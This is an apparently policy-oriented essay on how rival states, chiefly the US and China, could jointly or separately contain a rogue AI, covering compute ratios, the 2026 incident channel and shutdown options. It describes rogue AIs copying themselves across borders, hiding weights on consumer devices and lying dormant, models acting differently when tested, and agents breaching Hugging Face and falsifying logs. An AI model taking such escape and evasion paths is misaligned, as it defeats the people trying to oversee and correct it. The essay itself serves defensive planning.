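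American and Chinese search rates can be added together even if the two countries never divide the work, provided that their searches are independent. But the combined rate gives only the time until one of them finds the flaw. A Chinese discovery helps an American power company only if somebody tells the company about it.

Varian finds a different obstacle, which is that contributors to a sum have an incentive to leave the work to others. In his simplest model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does everything and the others do nothing. If that party is the United States, China's fraction f would be close to zero even without hostility. The United States would also spend too little, because it would ignore the benefit to everyone else.

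Even where efforts add up, they can be compared by subtraction instead of as a ratio. When Varian brings an attacker into his model, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. By subtraction, the full coalition leads by 98 points. The lead is 88 if China stands aside and 78 if China changes sides, so changing sides does twice as much harm as neutrality, compared with about nine times as much when measured by the ratio. The ratio suits a race to find flaws, where each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the searching. Subtraction may be better for a contest of strength at a single point, such as an attempt to flood a network with more traffic than it can handle.

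### Developing a remedy

A remedy might be a software patch, a way of recognising the rogue AI's traffic, or a drug against an engineered disease. Once one team has produced it, others can copy it, so the defence depends on the single best effort. Barrett's example is polio. Researchers in the United States developed both main vaccines with American money for American patients, and countries around the world then used them.

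By Barrett's reasoning, a country will probably pay for such a project alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. That was true of the United States and polio, and it would surely be true of a rogue AI attacking American networks. China's absence therefore does the least harm here. Under a strict best-shot rule, China's ten points add nothing to the United States' 72.

In practice rival holdings would add something, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If American teams have an 80% chance of finding a remedy in time and Chinese teams, working independently, have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one side succeeds is 86%. The gain is larger when the two sides use different methods, and it disappears if the Chinese teams can solve only problems the American teams would have solved anyway.

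One danger of a best-shot task is that everyone waits for somebody else to do it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where participants contributed in sequence. As the theory predicted, free riding was greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule.

The best effort may also not be good enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts the behaviour of proteins. Even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. In that case the defenders could have every chip in the world except the attacker's and still have no remedy.

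### Denying the rogue AI a place to run

To get rid of a rogue AI, defenders must find and shut down every copy, wherever it is running. This is close to a weakest-link task. Barrett compares such tasks to eradicating a disease, where failure in one country defeats the whole effort. If the rogue AI survives on chips in China, a perfect search of American data centres will not remove it, and it may later copy itself back into them.

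China's share of the ratio is a poor guide to its importance here, as is the share of any smaller country with enough chips to keep the rogue AI running. Varian shows that adding participants makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their combined effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest participant. Twenty more countries with data centres would help in the search for flaws, but would also give the rogue AI twenty more places where it could survive.

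The eradication of smallpox is the encouraging precedent. Barrett puts the campaign's extra cost at about $100 million over roughly ten years, and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. Every country gained, and rich countries helped to pay for the work in poor ones. Still, the campaign only narrowly succeeded. Smallpox also had no animal host in which to survive unnoticed, whereas a rogue AI could look for computers to run on and hide from the people searching for it.

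When the weakest link decides the outcome, the incentives are better in one respect than for the other tasks, because no country can rely on others' effort to replace its own. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each of them. But Varian's model has many stable outcomes, including one in which everybody does nothing because they expect nothing from the others. The best the parties can reach is the level of effort chosen by whichever of them gains least relative to its costs.

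The hopeful version also assumes that governments recognise the danger and act on it. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which prevented other countries from defending themselves, and that the disease spread around the world within weeks. China was under no legal obligation to report the outbreak.

The strict weakest-link rule somewhat overstates the problem. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extreme cases and allows for "weaker link" situations in between, where low contributions hurt most but the others still count. That fits a rogue AI better than it fits a virus, because a rogue AI confined to 1 point of compute is less dangerous than one with 11. Clearing the AI from the American data centres would therefore be worth doing even if it could survive elsewhere.

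### What the ratio leaves out

The formula has no term for speed, although compute that joins the defence in the second week can't help in the first. The totals also include some chips that are not yet running, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the manufacturer records the sale, and a data centre can then take weeks or months to put it into operation. Over longer periods, growth in compute may favour the defenders. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, if the rogue AI kept its one point but got no new chips, the ratio would rise from 99 to 1 to about 329 to 1 within a year. Most of that growth would be American. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, gives the United States 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the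 first half of 2026.

The compute figures only partly account for chip quality. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents measure that difference by comparing the chips' peak speed on simple 8-bit calculations. But a defence would consist largely of running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

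*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes Epoch AI's separate index of capacity for running agents. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip is worth eight of the older H200s, a much bigger advantage than peak computing power suggests. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provides about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak computing power. Chinese companies cannot freely buy these chips, so China's 10 points may be worth noticeably less in a defence. However, the index measures potential rather than actual performance, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

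Access to the systems under attack can matter more than either speed or quality. An AI in Virginia cannot repair the control system of a Chinese power station unless the people who run the station let it in, and they might reasonably refuse. If each state protects only its own networks, the single ratio of 99 to 1 is replaced by a separate ratio for each state. 72 points defend American networks and 10 defend Chinese ones, while the rogue AI can use its whole point against either, so it would do best to attack wherever the ratio was lowest.

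There is also no agreed ratio at which anyone is safe. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that defining a single balance between attack and defence in computer security is feasible or even desirable, because the term can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, or how easily one side can coerce the other. Defence against biological attacks would probably need a different ratio. A ratio of 8 to 1 might be enough to prevent human extinction but still leave a country without electricity for a month. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which of those outcomes to prevent before they could agree on a sufficient ratio.

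## Joint defence: what rivals would have to share, and what they have agreed

Joint defence means that rival states coordinate their use of information, models or compute against a rogue AI. Some forms require states to share very little. A single message about a software flaw may help the defence more than a great many chips, although the compute ratio does not include it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue them jointly. Its example of coordination is a statement on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul, and its example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. States facing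 a rogue AI could do either, but working together more closely requires them to show each other more.

### Six degrees of joint action

The least demanding step is for one government to warn the other that an AI has escaped, or that something on its networks looks like one. The warning reveals that a developer has lost control of a system, and perhaps how long the government took to notice. A hostile recipient could publish the news to embarrass the sender, or attack while the sender's best people were busy. It could also search for the rogue AI, since an escaped copy of a leading American model would be valuable to Chinese developers. The sender can also exaggerate the danger so that the recipient switches off systems it needs.

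To act on a warning, the recipient needs technical evidence, such as network addresses, samples of the AI's code and records of what it did on each machine. This evidence shows where the sender has sensors and what they can detect. It may also describe unrepaired software flaws, which the recipient's hackers could use. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar difficulty in research, where two states that want to estimate what AI-driven attacks could do to their infrastructure may have to describe that infrastructure to each other. The most useful evidence would be the rogue AI's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. Defenders could run copies in isolation and learn to recognise them. But anyone who has the weights has the model, so a government that handed them over would give its rival one of its most advanced systems.

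If the rogue AI can copy itself between countries, it may survive a shutdown that only one of them carries out. In a coordinated shutdown, both governments turn off chosen data centres or cut chosen network links at the same moment. Each has to tell the other which sites it will turn off, so each can infer which sites the other refuses to turn off. A state that secretly kept its data centres running would gain days or weeks of AI research on its rival. The two governments would also find it hard to agree on what counts as an equal sacrifice. If each country turned off half its chips, the United States would be turning off 36% of the world's compute and China 5%, and none of those chips could then help with the defence.

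Sharing defensive models or tools is riskier, because a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. The recipient could also train its own models on the shared model's answers. The sender can limit these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the recipient send requests, but then the recipient must show its rival the software that runs its banks and power stations. Simple tools are easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and American officials could explain the early devices without giving away weapons secrets.

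Lending compute would most help the state that has less of it. Suppose the rogue AI has one point and each state protects only its own networks. The ratio is then 72 to 1 for the United States and 10 to 1 for China. If the Americans lend 20 points, the ratios become 52 to 1 and 30 to 1. American officials would worry about what else the Chinese did with the chips, which could train a new model as easily as run a defence, and Chinese officials would worry about how much of their work the American operators could see. According to Bucknall and colleagues, one advantage of shared infrastructure is that each party can more easily detect a rival's progress on a system they both use. American policy is moving away from sharing, since the chip rule of November 2026 restricts even the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

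The most demanding step is a common command, in which one body assigns tasks to both states' models and chips. Only this would come close to the single team of 5,000 experts in Barak's example. The commanders would need to know which models and chips each state has, how well they work and how many are ready, which is much of what each state's spies are trying to find out about the other. Each government would suspect the other's officers of using its chips on their own country's problems first. A rogue AI that broke into the command system would also have a way into both countries' defences.

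More demanding forms of cooperation can bring smaller benefits. Washington would gain little from borrowing Chinese chips, because China's ten points barely change the American ratio. It would gain much more from a Chinese warning, or from Chinese engineers turning off a data centre where the rogue AI was running. Beijing would want warnings and shutdowns too, but because it has so little compute of its own, it would also have a strong interest in American models and chips.

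### Why rivals might cooperate

The best reason to expect cooperation is that neither government gains if people lose control of AI. An AI that nobody controls threatens American companies and the Chinese Communist Party alike, whereas a tariff or an export control may help one country at the other's expense. Neither country can be sure of getting rid of such an AI while it survives in the other. Bucknall and colleagues list dangers that no single actor can manage among the main reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology.

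American and Chinese leaders describe the danger in similar words. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, spoke in November of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which acknowledged that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could cause catastrophic harm.

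Domestic documents may be a better test of where governments agree than international declarations. For this reason, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) left out such declarations and compared 44 government and company documents from the United States and China. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk it tracked except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. Some of the strongest agreement was also about how much users should know about an AI system, which has little to do with a rogue AI.

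Each government may fear losing the AI race to the other more than it fears losing control of AI. After the September summit Trump said the United States led by a year or more and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. If both are right, the United States has a lead to protect and China has a reason to keep trying to close it. Both would find it hard to open their systems to each other, even in an emergency.

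### Two precedents

Rivals have joined forces against a common danger before without sharing a command or their most important technology. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the United States sent the Soviets about $11 billion worth of trucks, aircraft, food and other supplies. American and Soviet armies fought under separate commands and coordinated mainly by agreeing on the timing of offensives. The Americans and British kept their atomic bomb project secret from Stalin, who learned about it from his spies.

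Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as one result of the September summit that the two leaders recalled their countries' alliance in the Second World War. Relations within China during that war are a less flattering comparison. The Nationalist government and the Communists were both fighting Japan, but the Nationalists kept several hundred thousand troops around the main Communist base in the north-west, and the two sides resumed full-scale civil war within a year of Japan's defeat. Those troops resemble the compute that Washington or Beijing would keep in reserve against the other while a rogue AI was at large.

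Rival states would find it harder to unite against a rogue AI than the Allies did against Nazi Germany. The Allies knew who their enemy was and where its armies were, whereas a rogue AI could hide in the computers of the states fighting it. The war also lasted long enough for American trucks to reach the Soviet Union by ship, but a rogue AI might do its worst damage within days. In 1945 the Allies competed to capture German rocket engineers, and two governments might similarly compete for a copy of the rogue AI.

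The eradication of smallpox is closer to clearing a rogue AI out of every country. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to the World Health Organization's assembly in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the organisation's programme during its decisive years. Sharing vaccine revealed nothing about the donor's armed forces, but sharing a tool for detecting a rogue AI would reveal a good deal. The Soviet Union also secretly developed smallpox as a weapon during the campaign, so joint work against a danger does not prove that a partner has given up using it.

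### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published separate accounts and no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's account at the time mentioned only human control over the decision. The understanding involved no joint action. Each leader made a promise about his own country's weapons, and neither could check whether the other kept his.

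Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. In July, officials were planning AI talks for September, the first between the two governments since Trump's return to office, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's commerce ministry later announced that the two countries' chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, had agreed during trade talks from 20 to 23 September to set up an AI dialogue, and had already held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

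Each government published an account of the summit that followed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). That passage nearly matches Xinhua's list of results. In both texts, the governments establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, plan the next exchange for November, and agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

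The texts use different names for the technology. The White House says the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps to "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference probably has no practical effect, since Trump uses the new term for AI in general, but the two governments may have to settle the wording when they define an incident.

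According to AFP, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent, however, said later talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Protocols for such agents would be joint planning against a rogue AI, but neither official text mentions them.

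Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries. This was an American official's hope, and the September texts do not commit either government to exchange testing methods.

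Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, includes Xi's call for coordination on AI risks but does not mention the incident channel or a second session of the dialogue. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would be much broader than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but the Chinese account does not include it, and Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation. In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

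The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and they have not resolved their dispute over AI chips. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. The incident channel would be more reliable if it did not depend on either man or on the tariff talks.

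### What the incident channel leaves open

The two governments have agreed in principle to the first degree of joint action, warning. If they exchange testing methods as Bessent expects, they will have started on the second, although general advice about testing falls well short of evidence about a rogue AI that is still running. Neither official text provides for coordinated shutdowns, shared models, loans of computing power or a common command. VOA reports that McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

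Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify a warning through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The experts who spoke to VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

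Triolo's threshold suits a rogue AI better. An AI trying to survive might spend weeks copying itself from server to server without harming anyone, and under a rule based on harm, nobody would have to report it until it attacked. But a rule based on unauthorised access could produce many warnings, most of them about minor accidents, and each would reveal something to a rival about an American or Chinese company's security. The governments could deal with this by asking for very little information in a first message, and more only if the AI appeared to be spreading.

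A government also cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would probably also need technical staff for the channel, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Trade negotiators can create a channel, but someone must be available at any hour to judge from log files whether an AI has gone rogue. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants messages about incidents that affect nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly, which would require an agreed route around the usual hierarchy.

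Neither text requires the recipient of a warning to reply, search its own data centres or keep the information from its intelligence services. A treaty duty to remove a rogue AI exists only in proposals. The recipient might not even answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A government would hesitate to send a second warning if the first had been leaked to the press or used to mount a cyberattack.

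### What rivals can safely work on

Some of these gaps are technical, and scientists from both countries could work on them before an emergency. Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of AI safety research rivals can share at an acceptable risk. They consider four dangers: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. They assess four research areas against these dangers and judge verification and protocols less risky than infrastructure and evaluations.

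Verification means checking an existing claim about an AI system or its hardware. For example, a developer might claim to have trained a model on a particular set of data, and a verifier would confirm or refute the claim without having to find out what the data were. Both sides can therefore limit the exchange to information they have agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory by aircraft with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

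States could still abuse verification. An inspector counting chips in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and an engineer helping to design the verification method might insert a backdoor that lets his government fake compliance. One proposal is to develop the methods in the open and pay people who find faults in them. If verification worked, it would help most with coordinated shutdowns, where each state needs to know that the other has turned off its machines. But methods for checking how a state uses its compute are at an early stage, and would have to withstand physical tampering by the state that owns the chips.

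Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks for developers. They are comparatively safe to share because they mostly codify what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's AI systems to write them. One proposed protocol is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what information to report and to whom, which the incident channel lacks. Another is a standard for protecting model weights, which each country could implement in its own way without describing its defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use standards to favour their own interests.

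Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. Chips that run safety experiments can also be used to develop weapons, and a partner can tamper with shared software. The risk also varies within each area. The authors see little danger to national secrets in sharing general software frameworks for testing, such as the British institute's *Inspect*. Tests of whether a model can help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are more sensitive, because they can involve information that governments want to keep secret. So the exchange that Bessent expects would be fairly safe if officials discussed how to organise tests, but less safe if they handed over the tests themselves.

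Bucknall and colleagues base these judgements on reasoning and historical examples, not on measurements of leaks from real projects. They deal mainly with planned research and do not try to compare the benefits of each kind. In an emergency, a government might accept risks it would normally refuse. Even so, their ranking suggests that officials could sensibly start now by agreeing on how to define an incident and confirm a shutdown, and leave sharing models and compute until they trust each other more or have no choice.

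### Help without an agreement

Sharing needs no diplomacy when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable chips can then download and run the model. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many strong models, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. An American hospital or power company can therefore use a Chinese model to look for flaws in its own software without asking anyone in China. The developer does not learn what the user found and cannot withdraw a downloaded copy.

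Running Chinese software on American chips does not change the compute ratio, since China's ten points stay in China, but it may let the American chips do more for the defence. The benefit is probably greatest when American models are the problem, because a Chinese model may not share their faults. The Chinese model would be less independent if its developer had trained it partly on American models' answers.

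Defenders have practical reasons to want such a model too. The provider of a closed model may block requests to analyse malicious code, because it cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker. A victim may also not want to send confidential records to an outside company during an attack. With a downloaded model, analysts can keep the records on their own machines and adapt the model to the work.

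Criminals can download an open-weight model as easily as defenders can, and so can a rogue AI, which could use it as a helper without having to build one. Whether publication favours defenders or attackers depends on who makes better use of the model. Large companies with security teams may gain more than attackers do, while a small hospital with no security staff may gain nothing. Publication also cannot be limited to one emergency, because copies remain in circulation afterwards.

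Trust is a further obstacle. Running a model on one's own machines stops the developer from collecting the user's data through its service, but the weights could still contain a backdoor, and an American agency might reasonably refuse to let a Chinese model change a power station's software. It could still use the model to suggest flaws for American engineers to confirm themselves. The platforms that distribute models also need protection. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which distributes many open-weight models, and tried to falsify the logs, according to a Reuters report recounted by VOA. An attacker able to replace files on such a platform could pass tampered models to defenders in both countries.

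Most of this help currently flows from China to the United States, because Chinese developers publish more of their best work. China gets less in return as long as American companies keep their strongest models closed, and Trump's reluctance to "open it up" makes a change unlikely. Chinese developers publish by choice, and Beijing could stop them if it decided the models were too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Copies that Americans already have would still work, but they would fall behind newer systems. They would also give American defenders no information about a rogue AI running in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which only people in China could find and switch off.

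## Separate defence: what each state can do alone

If people in China found that rogue AI in Inner Mongolia and switched it off, Americans would be safer without having shared any chips, models or secrets. This is the appeal of separate defence, in which each state acts against the rogue AI within its own reach. The best argument for it is that an AI has to run on chips somewhere, and nearly every chip is in a building on some government's territory. If each government clears its own territory, no copy survives, and governments don't have to trust each other.

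*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to function worldwide: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and autonomous robots. People can physically shut down all five. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

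Joint defence tries to raise the ratio of the defenders' compute to the rogue AI's by putting more chips to work. In separate defence, each government raises the ratio mostly by taking away chips that the rogue AI is using. For that purpose, Chinese officials' access to Chinese data centres matters more than China's ten points of compute.

### Able, willing and quick

The argument holds only if every state with suitable chips is able and willing to remove the AI, and does so quickly enough. Because one failure leaves the AI running, the chance of success falls with each additional country involved. If copies are running in twelve countries, and each country independently has a 90% chance of removing its own in time, the chance that all twelve succeed is about 28%. If foreign help raised each country's chance to 99%, the chance that all twelve succeed would rise to about 89%. For an AI confined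 to one country, the same help would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 99%.

Even the United States may not be able to act as fast as the argument assumes. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. They consider the case where a power cut would be most useful, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. Disconnecting the site from the grid is an unreliable fallback, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials might also struggle to locate the AI.

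So a government's control over the chips on its territory depends heavily in practice on the companies that operate them. Most operators would probably cooperate once they believed the warning. But a rogue AI that rents servers under a false name looks like a paying customer, and the operator would have to rely on someone else's warning to cut it off.

State governors have emergency powers too. According to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, many state laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks let a governor commandeer private property after declaring an emergency. The institute fears abuse, so it wants legislators to restrict these powers before anyone uses them against AI. Unclear powers also cause delay, because a data centre's owner can challenge them in court.

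Speed depends first on noticing the problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published in July by the American research organisation RAND, found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Most importantly for separate defence, the study found that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Its recommendations include a shared definition, mandatory reporting, tracking of compute and regular exercises.

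Once somebody has recognised a rogue AI, governments can shorten the rest of the delay with a system for sending urgent warnings to leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

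Other countries, with about 18% of the world's compute, would have to be ready as well. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. American companies can also switch off their own servers in Europe or Malaysia from the United States, which gives the US government some control over compute in countries that are slow to act, but not in China.

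### Acting alone on a global scale

A powerful state that could not wait for others might try to stop the AI everywhere at once. A second RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three ways the United States might conceivably do this alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens human welfare and the survival of the American government. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

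The table lists the three methods of internet shutdown separately. Vermeer discusses rivals mainly as states that might retaliate, so the last column is partly an inference from his technical findings.

| Option | Could one state do it? | Cost to other countries | If a rival does not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, for their electromagnetic pulse | In principle, with enough warheads | Damage to power grids and electronics, and a risk of nuclear war | Needs no help from the rival, but could end in disaster if the rival retaliates |
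| Withdrawing internet routes | Probably not: most of the largest network operators are likely to be outside the United States | Loss of nearly all internet traffic | Networks that the rival keeps running still carry traffic |
| Shutting down the domain name system's root servers | Perhaps the United States, home to nine of the twelve operators | Most lookups of websites and services fail after about a day | Needs no Chinese operator, but Chinese networks could use saved copies of the root file |
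| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | No | Severe disruption, with some regions perhaps cut off | Connections inside the rival's territory survive |
| AI tools that spread and fight the rogue AI | Yes, if engineers can build them | Intrusion into foreign computers, and a danger of losing control of the tools | Needs no help, but the rival may block or delete the tools |

An electromagnetic pulse is the option that comes closest to something one state could do alone, and also the most dangerous. A nuclear warhead that explodes above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. The pulse is near full strength only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Many data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal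 walls reduces the field tenfold. The power grid would probably suffer more, and people would need it to fight whatever was left of the AI. Without prior communication, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, so even this option requires the rival's understanding, if not its help.

One way to shut down the internet is for the largest network operators to all stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Networks rely on these announcements to find one another, so most of the internet would become unreachable. Another way is to shut down the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. This would paralyse human users, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physical disconnection would be more robust but harder, because there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling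 the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and connections within each country would remain. All three methods would slow the AI's spread without removing any copies of it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

A state could more realistically isolate itself. Vermeer notes that forcing all the big American operators to withdraw their routes might cut the United States off from the rest of the world. China has more practice at isolation, since in 2009 the authorities cut most people in Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. A few state-owned companies carry its international traffic. Isolation requires no foreign consent and would give a state time to search for the AI at home. American isolation would badly disrupt other countries, because so many foreign companies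 rely on American cloud services. It would also cut American companies off from their own data centres abroad.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto infected machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. Tight human control may leave such a tool too constrained to win, but without that control it may become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks compute could make up for the constraints, because the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI would have to find machines and overcome their defences. That advantage might be enough if capability depends on compute.

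This is Barak's argument applied to a particular weapon, and it works best within a state's own borders. American companies could let a hunter into their networks and give it much of America's compute. But the hunter would have to break into Chinese computers to chase the rogue AI into China, and Chinese defenders would have good reason to treat that as an attack.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. He argues that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory through local, regional and national responses, instead of one state taking drastic global action.

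### What containment leaves behind

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by denying it infrastructure. "Threat neutralization" then removes the AI, and must be complete before anyone restores what they shut down. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial cases where an AI resists control. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate steps of increasing severity for adversarial cases. Each of these steps stays in force until people have verified that it worked.

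The least severe measures affect at most one data centre, and one state or company can take them alone. The next level includes closing groups of data centres and dividing up networks. The highest includes shutting down power supplies, which could harm billions of people. For accidents, his national circuit-breakers include legal authority to order emergency shutdowns, prepared ways of splitting a network and emergency control over who gets compute. His global ones are simultaneous shutdowns in several countries and agreed procedures for separating their infrastructure.

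Gruetzemacher says that no single nation could manage a major incident involving a deeply embedded AI without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. A state acting alone has its best chance in the early window he describes, when a capable AI has just escaped and still depends on identifiable computers and networks. He does not analyse geopolitics, however, and calls the lack of a discussion of international coordination one of his paper's main limitations.

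If the window closes, an AI may survive containment by lying dormant. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, it splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments seem to be relaxing their measures. This is a serious problem for the argument from territory, because officials can inspect data centres but not every phone and games console. A copy scattered this way would run very slowly, but it would only need to last until it could get back onto better chips.

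Separate national responses make this kind of survival easier. Gruetzemacher suggests imposing a containment measure only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measure would do. Two governments following that rule would act at different times if the AI hurt one of them more, and might also restore their networks at different times. If China reconnected after one week and the United States after three, copies that had survived in China could spread to the American networks when they came back.

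### American and Chinese plans

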